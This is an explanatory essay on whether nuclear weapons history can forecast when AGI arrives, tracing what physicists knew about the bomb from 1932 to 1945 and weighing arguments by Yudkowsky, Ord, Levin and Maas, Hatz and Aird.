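# Historical analogies for AI timelines: nuclear weapons, computing, and whether the mechanism must be understood first

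## What is being compared, and what it means to know a mechanism

Historical analogies for AI timelines are arguments that use the history of an earlier technology to judge when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The atomic bomb is the usual choice, but powered flight and the growth of computing power are also common. Supporters of the bomb analogy point out that an eminent physicist dismissed atomic energy only a dozen years before the first bomb. Critics answer that the physicists had a theory of what they were building, while AI researchers have no theory of intelligence. Part of this disagreement is about AI, but a good part comes from people drawing different conclusions from the same history and using the phrase "knowing the mechanism" to mean several different things.

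Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Authors differ on the exact bar. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), which discusses how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash programme, uses a stricter definition. It requires human level or better "in every cognitive domain", so falling short in one domain would disqualify a system. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is any AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a system with odd gaps in its abilities could still qualify if it did enough of the world's research or production.

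An AI timeline is a forecast of when one or the other arrives. Its most useful form is a probability distribution over years, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is and which question they answered. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay arguing that no unmistakable signal will come before AGI, cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One randomly chosen group answered a question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached 50 percent after 121 years. Another group answered a question about every task, and its forecast reached 50 percent after 44 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 77-year difference is very likely an effect of the wording.

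### Four conclusions from one history

The most familiar conclusion is that experts are unreliable when they dismiss a future technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), a proposal for how states should handle AI that surpasses people, retells the standard story. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, called atomic power "moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, read the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

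Other people conclude from the same history that the gap between idea and device can be short. The first bomb test, in 1945, came about seven years after the discovery of fission (the splitting of a heavy nucleus) in 1938. Yudkowsky generalises from the bomb and the aeroplane that a technology often still seems decades away five years before it appears, even to scientists at the centre of the work.

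Another claim is that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, can shorten the gap. Levin and Maas estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. A comparable "sprint" to AGI, as they define it, would shorten a path of more than a decade to roughly three and a half to eight years.

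The fourth conclusion is that capability can jump at a threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* rounds, the reaction runs at *k*ⁿ times its starting rate. After 1,000 rounds, it has shrunk to about 1/23,000 of that rate if *k* = 0.99 and grown about 21,000-fold if *k* = 1.01. So a 2 percent change in *k* can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Some people expect AI to cross a similar threshold once it is good enough to improve itself, a process known as an "intelligence explosion".

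Some of these conclusions could be wrong and others right, and they bear on timelines in different ways. If denials are unreliable, a forecaster should give less weight to "never" and "not for fifty years", but that alone yields no date. Yudkowsky thinks that confident predictions are rarely possible beyond a year or two. The threshold argument concerns what happens after a certain point, not when that point comes. Only the short gap and the crash programme bear directly on how long the work takes, and whether the conclusion about the crash programme applies depends on what the builders already know.

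### Four things to know about a device

Saying that physicists "knew the mechanism" of the bomb conflates several kinds of knowledge that they acquired at different times. A person can know that an effect is possible, the causal principle behind it, the quantities it requires, or a way to engineer it and a test that would show success. The table shows what was known of each for the bomb by the end of the project, and the corresponding answers for AGI, most of which are disputed.

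| What one can know | Atomic bomb | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| That the effect is possible | Nobody knew of a chain reaction in nature; the first reactor supplied the proof in 1942 | Human brains show that general intelligence is possible; some doubt that computers can match it |
| The causal principle | Neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons | Either learning at large scale is enough, or something essential is still missing |
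| The quantities needed | Physicists could measure neutron yields and calculate a critical mass | Performance rises with computing power and data; nobody agrees how much AGI takes |
| The route, and a test of success | A list of separate engineering problems, with an explosion as the test | No agreed list and no agreed test |

In the first row, AGI is better placed than the bomb was because brains are an existence proof, a natural case showing that the effect can occur. Radioactivity had long shown that atoms hold energy, but a self-sustaining reaction was a conjecture until somebody built one. An existence proof does not necessarily help forecast a date, however. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but no one could have worked out from them that people would fly in 1903.

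The causal principle can also be discovered well before the rest. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element would sustain one. For AGI, people dispute whether anyone has the principle yet. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what mechanisms in the brain produce general intelligence, or what it would take to emulate them. They thought basic discoveries most likely remained to be made. But they also described the possibility that adding parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), data and computing power to a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be enough, in which case researchers already had the principle without recognising it.

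Knowing the quantities would mean knowing how much progress a given amount of each input produces, a relation that Levin and Maas call the production function for AGI. Their paper includes a good example of a number offered without one. When GPT-3 appeared, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton joked that extrapolating its performance implied that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2 to the power of 42. A critical mass, by contrast, can be calculated from measured properties of the material.

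Funding is useful once researchers know which problems to spend it on. By 1942 the bomb project had a roadmap, a list of defined sub-problems whose solutions would together yield the device. Separate teams could work on sub-problems such as isotope separation and metallurgy at the same time. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 4 or even 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known where to put the money. They use the word "runway" for the later stage, when a roadmap exists and massive funding could finish the job within a few years. In AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative was a premature start. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what would now be called AGI, and according to Levin and Maas,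 the agency had misjudged how close that goal was.

The roadmap also assumes agreement on what counts as success. Everyone at the test site could tell whether the bomb had gone off, but two competent people can watch the same AI system and disagree about whether it is AGI, which makes it harder to say which sub-problems are left.

Since outsiders cannot inspect a roadmap, Levin and Maas suggest watching how well-informed actors behave. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they took as a sign that the field had not reached the runway. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues described several "AI Manhattan Projects" as under way, funded by some of the most powerful corporations. By Levin and Maas's test, this is evidence for a runway. But it is evidence of what funders believe, and DARPA's funders believed something similar in 1983.

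### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an argument from analogy as a comparison between a source case and a target case. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is the bomb and the target is AGI. The known resemblances might be a scientific breakthrough, rivalry between states, and researchers who warn of the danger. The further feature is whatever the speaker wants to infer about AGI, such as arrival within seven years.

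Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument, because a resemblance may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too, since this logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

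Counting shared features ignores how they are connected in the source case to the feature being inferred. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required that this connection be causal, and that nobody have a compelling reason to deny the same connection in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and correctly inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he had no causal account linking those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's later, looser version requires a clear connection in the source, whether causal, mathematical or statistical, and no critical difference in the target that would break it.

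Franklin's success is less encouraging for AGI forecasters than it may seem, because he reached a yes-or-no conclusion and called for an experiment to test it. A predicted date for AGI can only be tested by waiting.

The strength of the claim matters as well. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think those planets might hold life. Galileo drew a much stronger conclusion from an analogy. He saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, recognised the way dawn lights mountain tops first on Earth, and inferred that the moon has mountains. He could also make a reasonable estimate of their height, because light and shadow follow the same geometry in both places.

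Using the bomb to forecast a date for AGI requires an analogy like Galileo's, but such forecasts usually rest on one closer to Reid's. The seven years from fission to the first test depended on how many sub-problems there were, how hard each proved, and how much a country at war would spend on them. As the 1932 example illustrates, money and urgency speed up work only when there is a roadmap to spend the money on. The roadmap is therefore a critical feature in Bartha's sense, and people dispute whether AGI has one. If it does, the comparison supports the claim that a crash program could work, but the program's length would still depend on AGI's own sub-problems, and there is no reason to expect those to take seven years in total.

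### Why a policy lesson can do with less

Scholars of AI governance have drawn heavily on nuclear history, often fruitfully, which can seem to answer the objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain. They cover international security, treaties and institutions, domestic safety rules, and how societies first try to control a new technology. Critics of the comparison stress that AI is a general-purpose technology while a bomb is a narrow military one, that software is hard to monitor, and that private firms lead AI development.

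Her main finding is that much of the literature does not depend on the two cases being closely alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe a rivalry even where conditions differ. The early plans for international control of atomic energy make similarly bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. The history also contains warnings, some of which depend on the differences between the cases. For example, many of the writers she covers conclude that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle with AI, because inspectors can track uranium far more easily than code.

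The finding holds up for policy, though Hatz selected works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations from it, so nearly all of them come from people who had already decided that the comparison was worth their time. The finding does not extend to predicting dates. A difference between the cases that rules out borrowing a policy still shows the reader that the policy will not work, but a difference that invalidates a forecast leaves the reader without one.

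A policy lesson from history may depend little on timing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), one of the works in the review, studies the bomb as a well-documented case of people developing a transformative technology. Hatz reports that Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the project that even very tight security would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader, so nobody should put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. This advice applies equally whether AGI is four or forty years away. Ord also cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and other authors in the review point out that the bomb is a sample of one.

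Hatz observes that several of these studies concentrate on the years from 1938 to 1945 and implicitly treat that period as the counterpart of AI today, when researchers expect much more powerful systems soon. That is a reasonable way to set up a study of governance, but in a forecast it assumes the answer. If AI today corresponds to 1932, the analogy implies thirteen years until the equivalent of the 1945 bomb. If it corresponds to 1938, the wait is seven years, and if to 1942, when the roadmap had become clear, three. Nuclear history alone cannot settle which year fits, because that depends on how much AI researchers already know about the principle, the quantities and the route.

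## What physicists knew, and when, from 1932 to 1945

Between 1932 and 1945, physicists learned at different times that a bomb was possible, how it would work, how much material it needed and how to build it. For part of that period, the best-informed people had the right idea but badly wrong numbers, and the man who first had the idea gave it up at one point.

### A chain reaction with no element to run it

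James Chadwick discovered the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow neutron can get inside. Physicists now had a good tool for causing nuclear reactions, but they had no way to make one reaction trigger the next.

In 1933, Szilard realized that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and emitted two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. At first he could not see what experiments would find such an element. Richard Rhodes dates the idea to Tuesday 12 September in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), though the exact day is open to dispute. In *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from tapes he made decades later, Szilard recalled only that the idea came to him on a London street that September, after he read of Rutherford's "moonshine" speech.

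Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron. Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong and that beryllium is stable. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. An early version named uranium and thorium among the elements that could release energy by breaking up, but he had no evidence that either would emit extra neutrons. The finished patent relied partly on clusters of bound neutrons that nobody had shown to exist.

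Szilard then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements in turn, which he estimated would cost £2,000, about $10,000 at the time. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money, and the physicists Szilard approached showed no enthusiasm. By 1938 he was down to indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. Two weeks of experiments at Rochester, New York, explained this without any splitting of nuclei. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

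In 1933, Szilard did not know the mechanism well enough for anyone to plan a device. His idea depended on a condition that nobody had shown to be true. A physicist could reasonably have declined to fund him in 1935, because his proposal lacked its essential component and contained several mistakes.

### Fission, and the neutrons it releases

In the same month that Szilard gave up, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus was splitting in two (Cameron Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Szilard heard the news in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner. He saw immediately that the fragments would be too heavy for their charge and so should shed neutrons. Enrico Fermi had independently thought of the same possibility but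 put the chance at only about ten percent.

Szilard's simple test for whether fission releases neutrons used a result from 1934, when he was pursuing the wrong element. He and T. A. Chalmers had shown that radium's gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. If slow neutrons went into uranium and fast ones came out, the fast ones had to come from fission. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and took it to Columbia University with a block of beryllium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group at Columbia confirmed the result with the same neutron source and a different apparatus. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris also found the neutrons and published first, according to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021).

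These experiments supplied the missing part of Szilard's idea, but they did not show that a chain reaction would run. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which captures many neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson spent the following months testing uranium mixed with water, which slows neutrons and makes them better at causing fission. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to conclude that the mixture would sustain a reaction. George Placzek pointed out that the water absorbed neutrons too, and that removing some of it would make the uranium capture more of them. Szilard switched to graphite, and his calculations that July looked promising.

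A year later, physicists still did not know whether a chain reaction was possible. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the project, Smyth reports that after the experiments of spring 1940 a chain reaction was "not definitely proven" but "still further from being definitely disproven". Most of this work did not point to a bomb either. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons can produce power, but each round of fissions takes too long to produce a large explosion.

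### How fast a reaction multiplies

The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. It equals the average number of neutrons released per fission, ν (nu), times the chance that a neutron causes another fission instead of escaping or being captured. Uranium-235 releases about 2.6 neutrons per fission, so *k* exceeds 1 if more than about 39 percent of them cause another fission. A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it produces them throughout its volume but loses them only through its surface. The critical mass is the amount of material at which *k* equals 1.

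Suppose *k* is 2. One fission causes two, those cause four, and after 81 generations the total is 2⁸¹ − 1, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so 81 generations are roughly enough to fission all of it. Half the energy comes from the last generation and 99.9 percent from the last ten. But the uranium heats up and expands as it reacts, which lets neutrons escape and lowers *k*. If this stops the reaction ten generations early, the bomb releases about a thousandth of the energy.

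In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a uranium nucleus. In that time the hot uranium would burst its container and spread out, so the blast would be on the scale of an ordinary explosive. They argued that in nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would cause fission without being slowed first. They estimated that each generation of fissions would take 2.6 billionths of a second, so 81 generations would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second, and much of the material could fission before it flew apart.

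This was the working principle of the bomb, and it came more than a year after the discovery of fission. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already argued that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large, pure sample of it. The two men said that earlier discussions had overlooked this possibility.

### A sound theory with the wrong numbers

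Peierls could answer because he had already worked out the theory of critical size. His paper reached a journal in June 1939 and contained no numerical estimate. Reed's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* explains that he lacked reliable values for the number of neutrons per fission and for the cross-sections, which measure how likely a nucleus is to undergo a given process when neutrons pass. With modern values, the average of his two formulas gives a critical mass only about 14 percent above the standard calculation.

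Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the version that Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, used from 1943:

*r* = (π/√3) × *f* ÷ (*n* × √((ν − 1) × *F* × *T*))

Here *r* is the critical radius, *n* is the number of atoms per unit of volume, *F* is the fission cross-section, and *T* is the transport cross-section, which covers collisions that absorb or deflect neutrons. The correction *f* improves the result for a sphere not much bigger than the distance a neutron travels between collisions. With modern values, the equation gives a radius of about 8.9 centimetres and a mass of 55 kilograms. A detailed computer simulation gives 46 kilograms, so this one-line equation overestimates the mass by only about 20 percent.

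Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at 0.6 kilograms, about 77 times too low. They took the fission cross-section to be 10 barns, while the modern value is about 1.2. Almost all of the error came from the inputs, since the Los Alamos formula gives 0.44 kilograms with the same numbers. They called the critical size the "only uncertainty" in their conclusions and said that their estimate relied on theoretical ideas that experiments had not confirmed.

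Scholars disagree about how forgivable the mistake in the Frisch-Peierls estimate of the critical mass was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points to two physically wrong assumptions: a fission cross-section twenty times the value known in 1940, and no scattering, although experiments had already shown that scattering was large. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that 10 barns was a reasonable guess for the cross-section at the time. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the low mass. The harsher view has some merit, because a published measurement implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns, and James Chadwick noticed the conflict. But he also correctly suspected that the published measurement was too low, so he began a programme at Liverpool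 to measure the cross-section properly.

The error mattered for the schedule. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, a critical mass of 600 grams would take six days to produce, and one of 46 kilograms would take about fifteen months. Someone who understood the principle perfectly but had one constant wrong could therefore have misjudged the production time by more than a year.

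Later estimates varied considerably. The British government set up the MAUD Committee in response to the memorandum. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the project, describes the committee's task as examining enrichment, reactor design and the properties of uranium-235. The table shows estimates for a bare sphere of uranium-235, taken from Mark Chadwick's history unless noted below.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass |
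|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| Spring 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | about 60 kg |
| August 1945 | Werner Heisenberg, on hearing of Hiroshima | 2 tons |
| Modern value | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

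According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016), Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear theorist, at first refused to believe the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked him why he used to say 50 kilograms. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) reports that Heisenberg had apparently never done a bomb calculation before that month, so the two tons should probably be treated as an offhand belief. Reed's *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* describes another large estimate, which Perrin published in May 1939, of about 40 tonnes, or 12 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. That estimate was for natural uranium oxide, a different material from the one in the bomb. Frisch and Peierls noted the following year that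 even a large block of ordinary uranium would not sustain a chain reaction.

Oppenheimer's 1943 figure of 60 kilograms was closer to the truth than his inputs would suggest. His fission cross-section was too high and his neutron count was too low, and these errors partly cancelled. A more accurate measurement of one input could therefore make an estimate worse until the other was corrected too. Mark Chadwick also found that putting the constants Oppenheimer listed into the formula gives 77 kilograms, not 60.

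By late 1941 the people advising the British and American governments were nonetheless almost certain that a bomb would work. In October James Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99 percent chance that pure uranium-235 would react explosively. The American committee that estimated the required mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms called its conclusion about as sure as an untried prediction could be. The wide range was compatible with this confidence because a bomb was possible at any mass within it. The mass would determine how large the factories had to be and how long they had to run.

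### The pile, plutonium and the test

The Manhattan Project began in August 1942, before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team produced the first on 2 December, in a pile of natural uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. The pile's *k*, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, peaked at about 1.0006. At that value the number of neutrons takes about 1,156 generations to double, compared with one at *k* = 2. A small share of neutrons also emerge seconds after the fission, which slows the growth further and gives operators time to control it with rods.

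The pile proved that fission can sustain itself with slow neutrons, but it did not test a fast-neutron explosion. It also provided a practical way to make plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Chemists at Berkeley had discovered it only in December 1940. Several physicists had used the theory of fission to predict that plutonium would be useful in a bomb, some of them probably before anyone had made it. Yet in 1942 the largest purified sample weighed about two millionths of a gram, and much of the metal's behaviour was still guesswork in 1943.

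Los Alamos opened in March 1943 and planned to build both uranium-235 and plutonium bombs with a gun that would fire one piece of the metal into another to form a supercritical mass. Frisch and Peierls had already warned that the pieces must come together quickly, because a stray neutron could start the reaction early and waste most of the energy. In 1944 the laboratory learned that this danger ruled out the gun for plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which often fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons, and a gun was too slow to bring the pieces together before one of these neutrons started the reaction.

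The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. In the formula for *r*, the critical radius is inversely proportional to density, so the critical mass is inversely proportional to density squared. Doubling the density therefore cuts the critical mass to a quarter, and compression can make a safely subcritical piece of plutonium supercritical without adding any metal. Implosion relied on the same fission physics, but the engineering was much harder because the shock had to arrive evenly from every direction.

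Meanwhile, physicists were still designing around predicted critical masses. According to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos*, the laboratory did not have amounts of uranium and plutonium comparable to the critical mass until early 1945. Experimenters then added material in steps and measured how much it multiplied the neutrons from a source. They plotted the inverse of this multiplication and extended the line to zero, where multiplication would be infinite, to find the critical size without reaching it.

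On 16 July 1945 the project tested a plutonium implosion bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without a full test, a sign of how much more the builders trusted that design.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, makes the common claim that the hard scientific work was finished before the project started and that very little nuclear physics remained. The paper dates the neutron to 1930, two years too early, and describes the principles of fission as the work of the 1930s, though fission was less than four years old in August 1942. It is right that the principle came first, but it understates how much physics remained. The project took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them at Los Alamos to measure nuclear constants, many of which had uncertainties above 25 to 50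 percent at the start. By 1945 the uncertainty was often below 5 to 10 percent. Mark Chadwick writes that estimates of the critical mass changed so much in the meantime that the scientists' moods rose and fell with them.

### The year in which the mechanism was known

The table sets each step against what physicists could have claimed at the time. "Route" means a list of the remaining problems.

| Step | Time to Trinity | Is it possible? | Principle | Quantities | Route |
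|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron, 1932 | about 13 years | No evidence | None | None | None |
| Szilard's idea, September 1933 | 11 years 10 months | Conjecture | An outline, with no element | None | None |
| Fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months | Plausible | Splitting seen, extra neutrons not yet | None | None |
| Extra neutrons, March 1939 | 6 years 4 months | Likely to some, doubtful to others | Chain reaction yes, bomb no | First rough values | None for a bomb |
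| Memorandum, March 1940 | 5 years 4 months | Calculated | Yes | Mass 77 times too low | A sketch |
| Project starts, August 1942 | 2 years 11 months | Near-certain to its advisers | Yes | Mass within a wide range | Yes, though the plutonium gun would fail |
| Chicago pile, December 1942 | 2 years 7 months | Shown for slow neutrons | Yes | Still a wide range | As above |
| Switch to implosion, 1944 | about 1 year | As above | Yes | Constants much improved | Revised |

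Physicists did not know the mechanism of the bomb in 1933, knew part of it in 1939, and knew it by 1942. In 1939 they knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but most had not thought of using fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 and could not have said how much of it a bomb would need. People who say the bomb took three years are counting from 1942, when the principle was settled and most of the remaining work was production, measurement and design, while those who say seven are counting from the unexpected discovery of fission in a chemistry laboratory in 1938.

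The five years between Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission are even less useful as a typical interval, because they could easily have been shorter. Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but did not recognise what they had done. If they had, Szilard would have had the element he was looking for within about a year of his idea.

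## The view that nuclear history warns against confident denial

In 1939, just after the discovery of fission, nuclear physicists tended to think that if anyone built an atomic weapon, it would be the next generation. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) reached this conclusion in *Nuclear Fission* by studying how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery. The first bomb test came in 1945.

Several writers on AI treat misjudgements like this one as a warning. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky (in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence"), the philosopher Toby Ord (in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They conclude only that it is unsafe to rely on experts who confidently say that a technology is impossible or far off. The claim that AGI is probably near is much stronger and needs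 different evidence.

### Why a technology can look distant until it arrives

The argument relies mainly on three stories. Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, and in Ord's telling Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Ord concludes that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not "to bet our lives against it". Russell used the Rutherford story to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had written of AI in terms of centuries. Russell said that only hours may separate an authoritative "impossible" from the insight that disproves it.

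Yudkowsky also argues that such mistakes should be common, because an expert who says "fifty years" often means only that they cannot see how to do it. Not seeing how feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two, so the estimate is weak evidence about the date. The few people inside the leading project eventually know better. Three months before his pile ran, Fermi no longer thought a reactor was decades away, but a physicist outside the project could still have thought so on the day it ran.

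Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier work on what current tools barely make possible, so their work always feels hard, however close the goal is.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was a big advance on Winograd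 schemas, though not to 80 percent. Yudkowsky's point was that anyone with a model of AI progress good enough to rule out AGI for decades should also have some two-year predictions ready. This is his own recollection of a single panel, but the test is fair and does not depend on any analogy with the bomb.

The "fire alarm" in his title refers to a 1968 social psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did not react. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but that alarms work because they let people leave without looking foolish. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will be able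 to argue that any advance short of AGI does not count.

Yudkowsky returned to the example of nuclear weapons in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They point out that Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready to test in six years. They say that they cannot predict when dangerous AI will arrive either, and that this is different from knowing that it is a long way off.

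The novelist H. G. Wells had foreseen the weapon even earlier. In *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Szilard, who read it in 1932, noted that Wells had placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, about when it happened, and the atomic war in 1956. Wells predicted the bomb three decades in advance, but it was first used in 1945, eleven years before his date.

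### Rutherford's remark

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, strongly agrees with Ord's modest conclusion but thinks Ord and Yudkowsky make the historical cases look clearer than they are. Readers replied at length in the comments, and some of their replies are as useful as his criticism.

Reports differ on whether Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power applied only to the methods and knowledge of the time. *Nature* reported that he called hopes of getting power from atomic transmutation "the merest moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". According to a Rutherford biography cited by the editors of Szilard's memoir, he said of controlling atomic energy in a commercially useful way that "we are not likely ever to be able to do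 so". The limited claim was true, but the one with "ever" turned out to be false.

Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. A proton that hit a nucleus released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit one that the machine used far more energy than it produced. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in this context and compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Europhysics News (2011) similarly argues that the remark is true of a single reaction and that only a chain reaction changes this. So Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. If he did say "ever", he made the mistake Yudkowsky describes of judging the future by the tools of the day.

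Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the timing Ord describes as the "very next morning" was not a coincidence. Aird thought this made the failed prediction less surprising. A commenter replied that it makes forecasting look even harder, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to provoke the discovery. The commenter added that if denials regularly had this effect, they would be least reliable about the biggest risks. Aird largely conceded the point, and rightly, because a forecast is still unreliable if making it causes it to fail.

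Rutherford may not have meant what he said. *Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argued that Rutherford's later denials were a deliberate policy to disguise and postpone the prospect of a devastating new weapon. Some of the evidence fits. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared the atom's energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace, and he told a public meeting much the same in 1916. But he also once reassured a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and that he slept soundly at night, which sounds like sincere disbelief. Badash and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that irritation at wild speculation probably prompted the 1933 remark.

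Ord says that concealment would not change the lesson, because the public still could not have trusted a leading authority. Aird replies that it would limit the lesson to experts who have a reason to hide their views, such as a fear of drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Aird's point is fair for technology in general, but it is less reassuring about AGI, where some experts could have that reason.

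### Fermi's ten percent

When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Aird points out that Fermi may not have made a forecasting error, because events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, and nobody can tell from one outcome whether a forecaster's probabilities are good. If Fermi had meant one percent, the outcome would count ten times as heavily against him.

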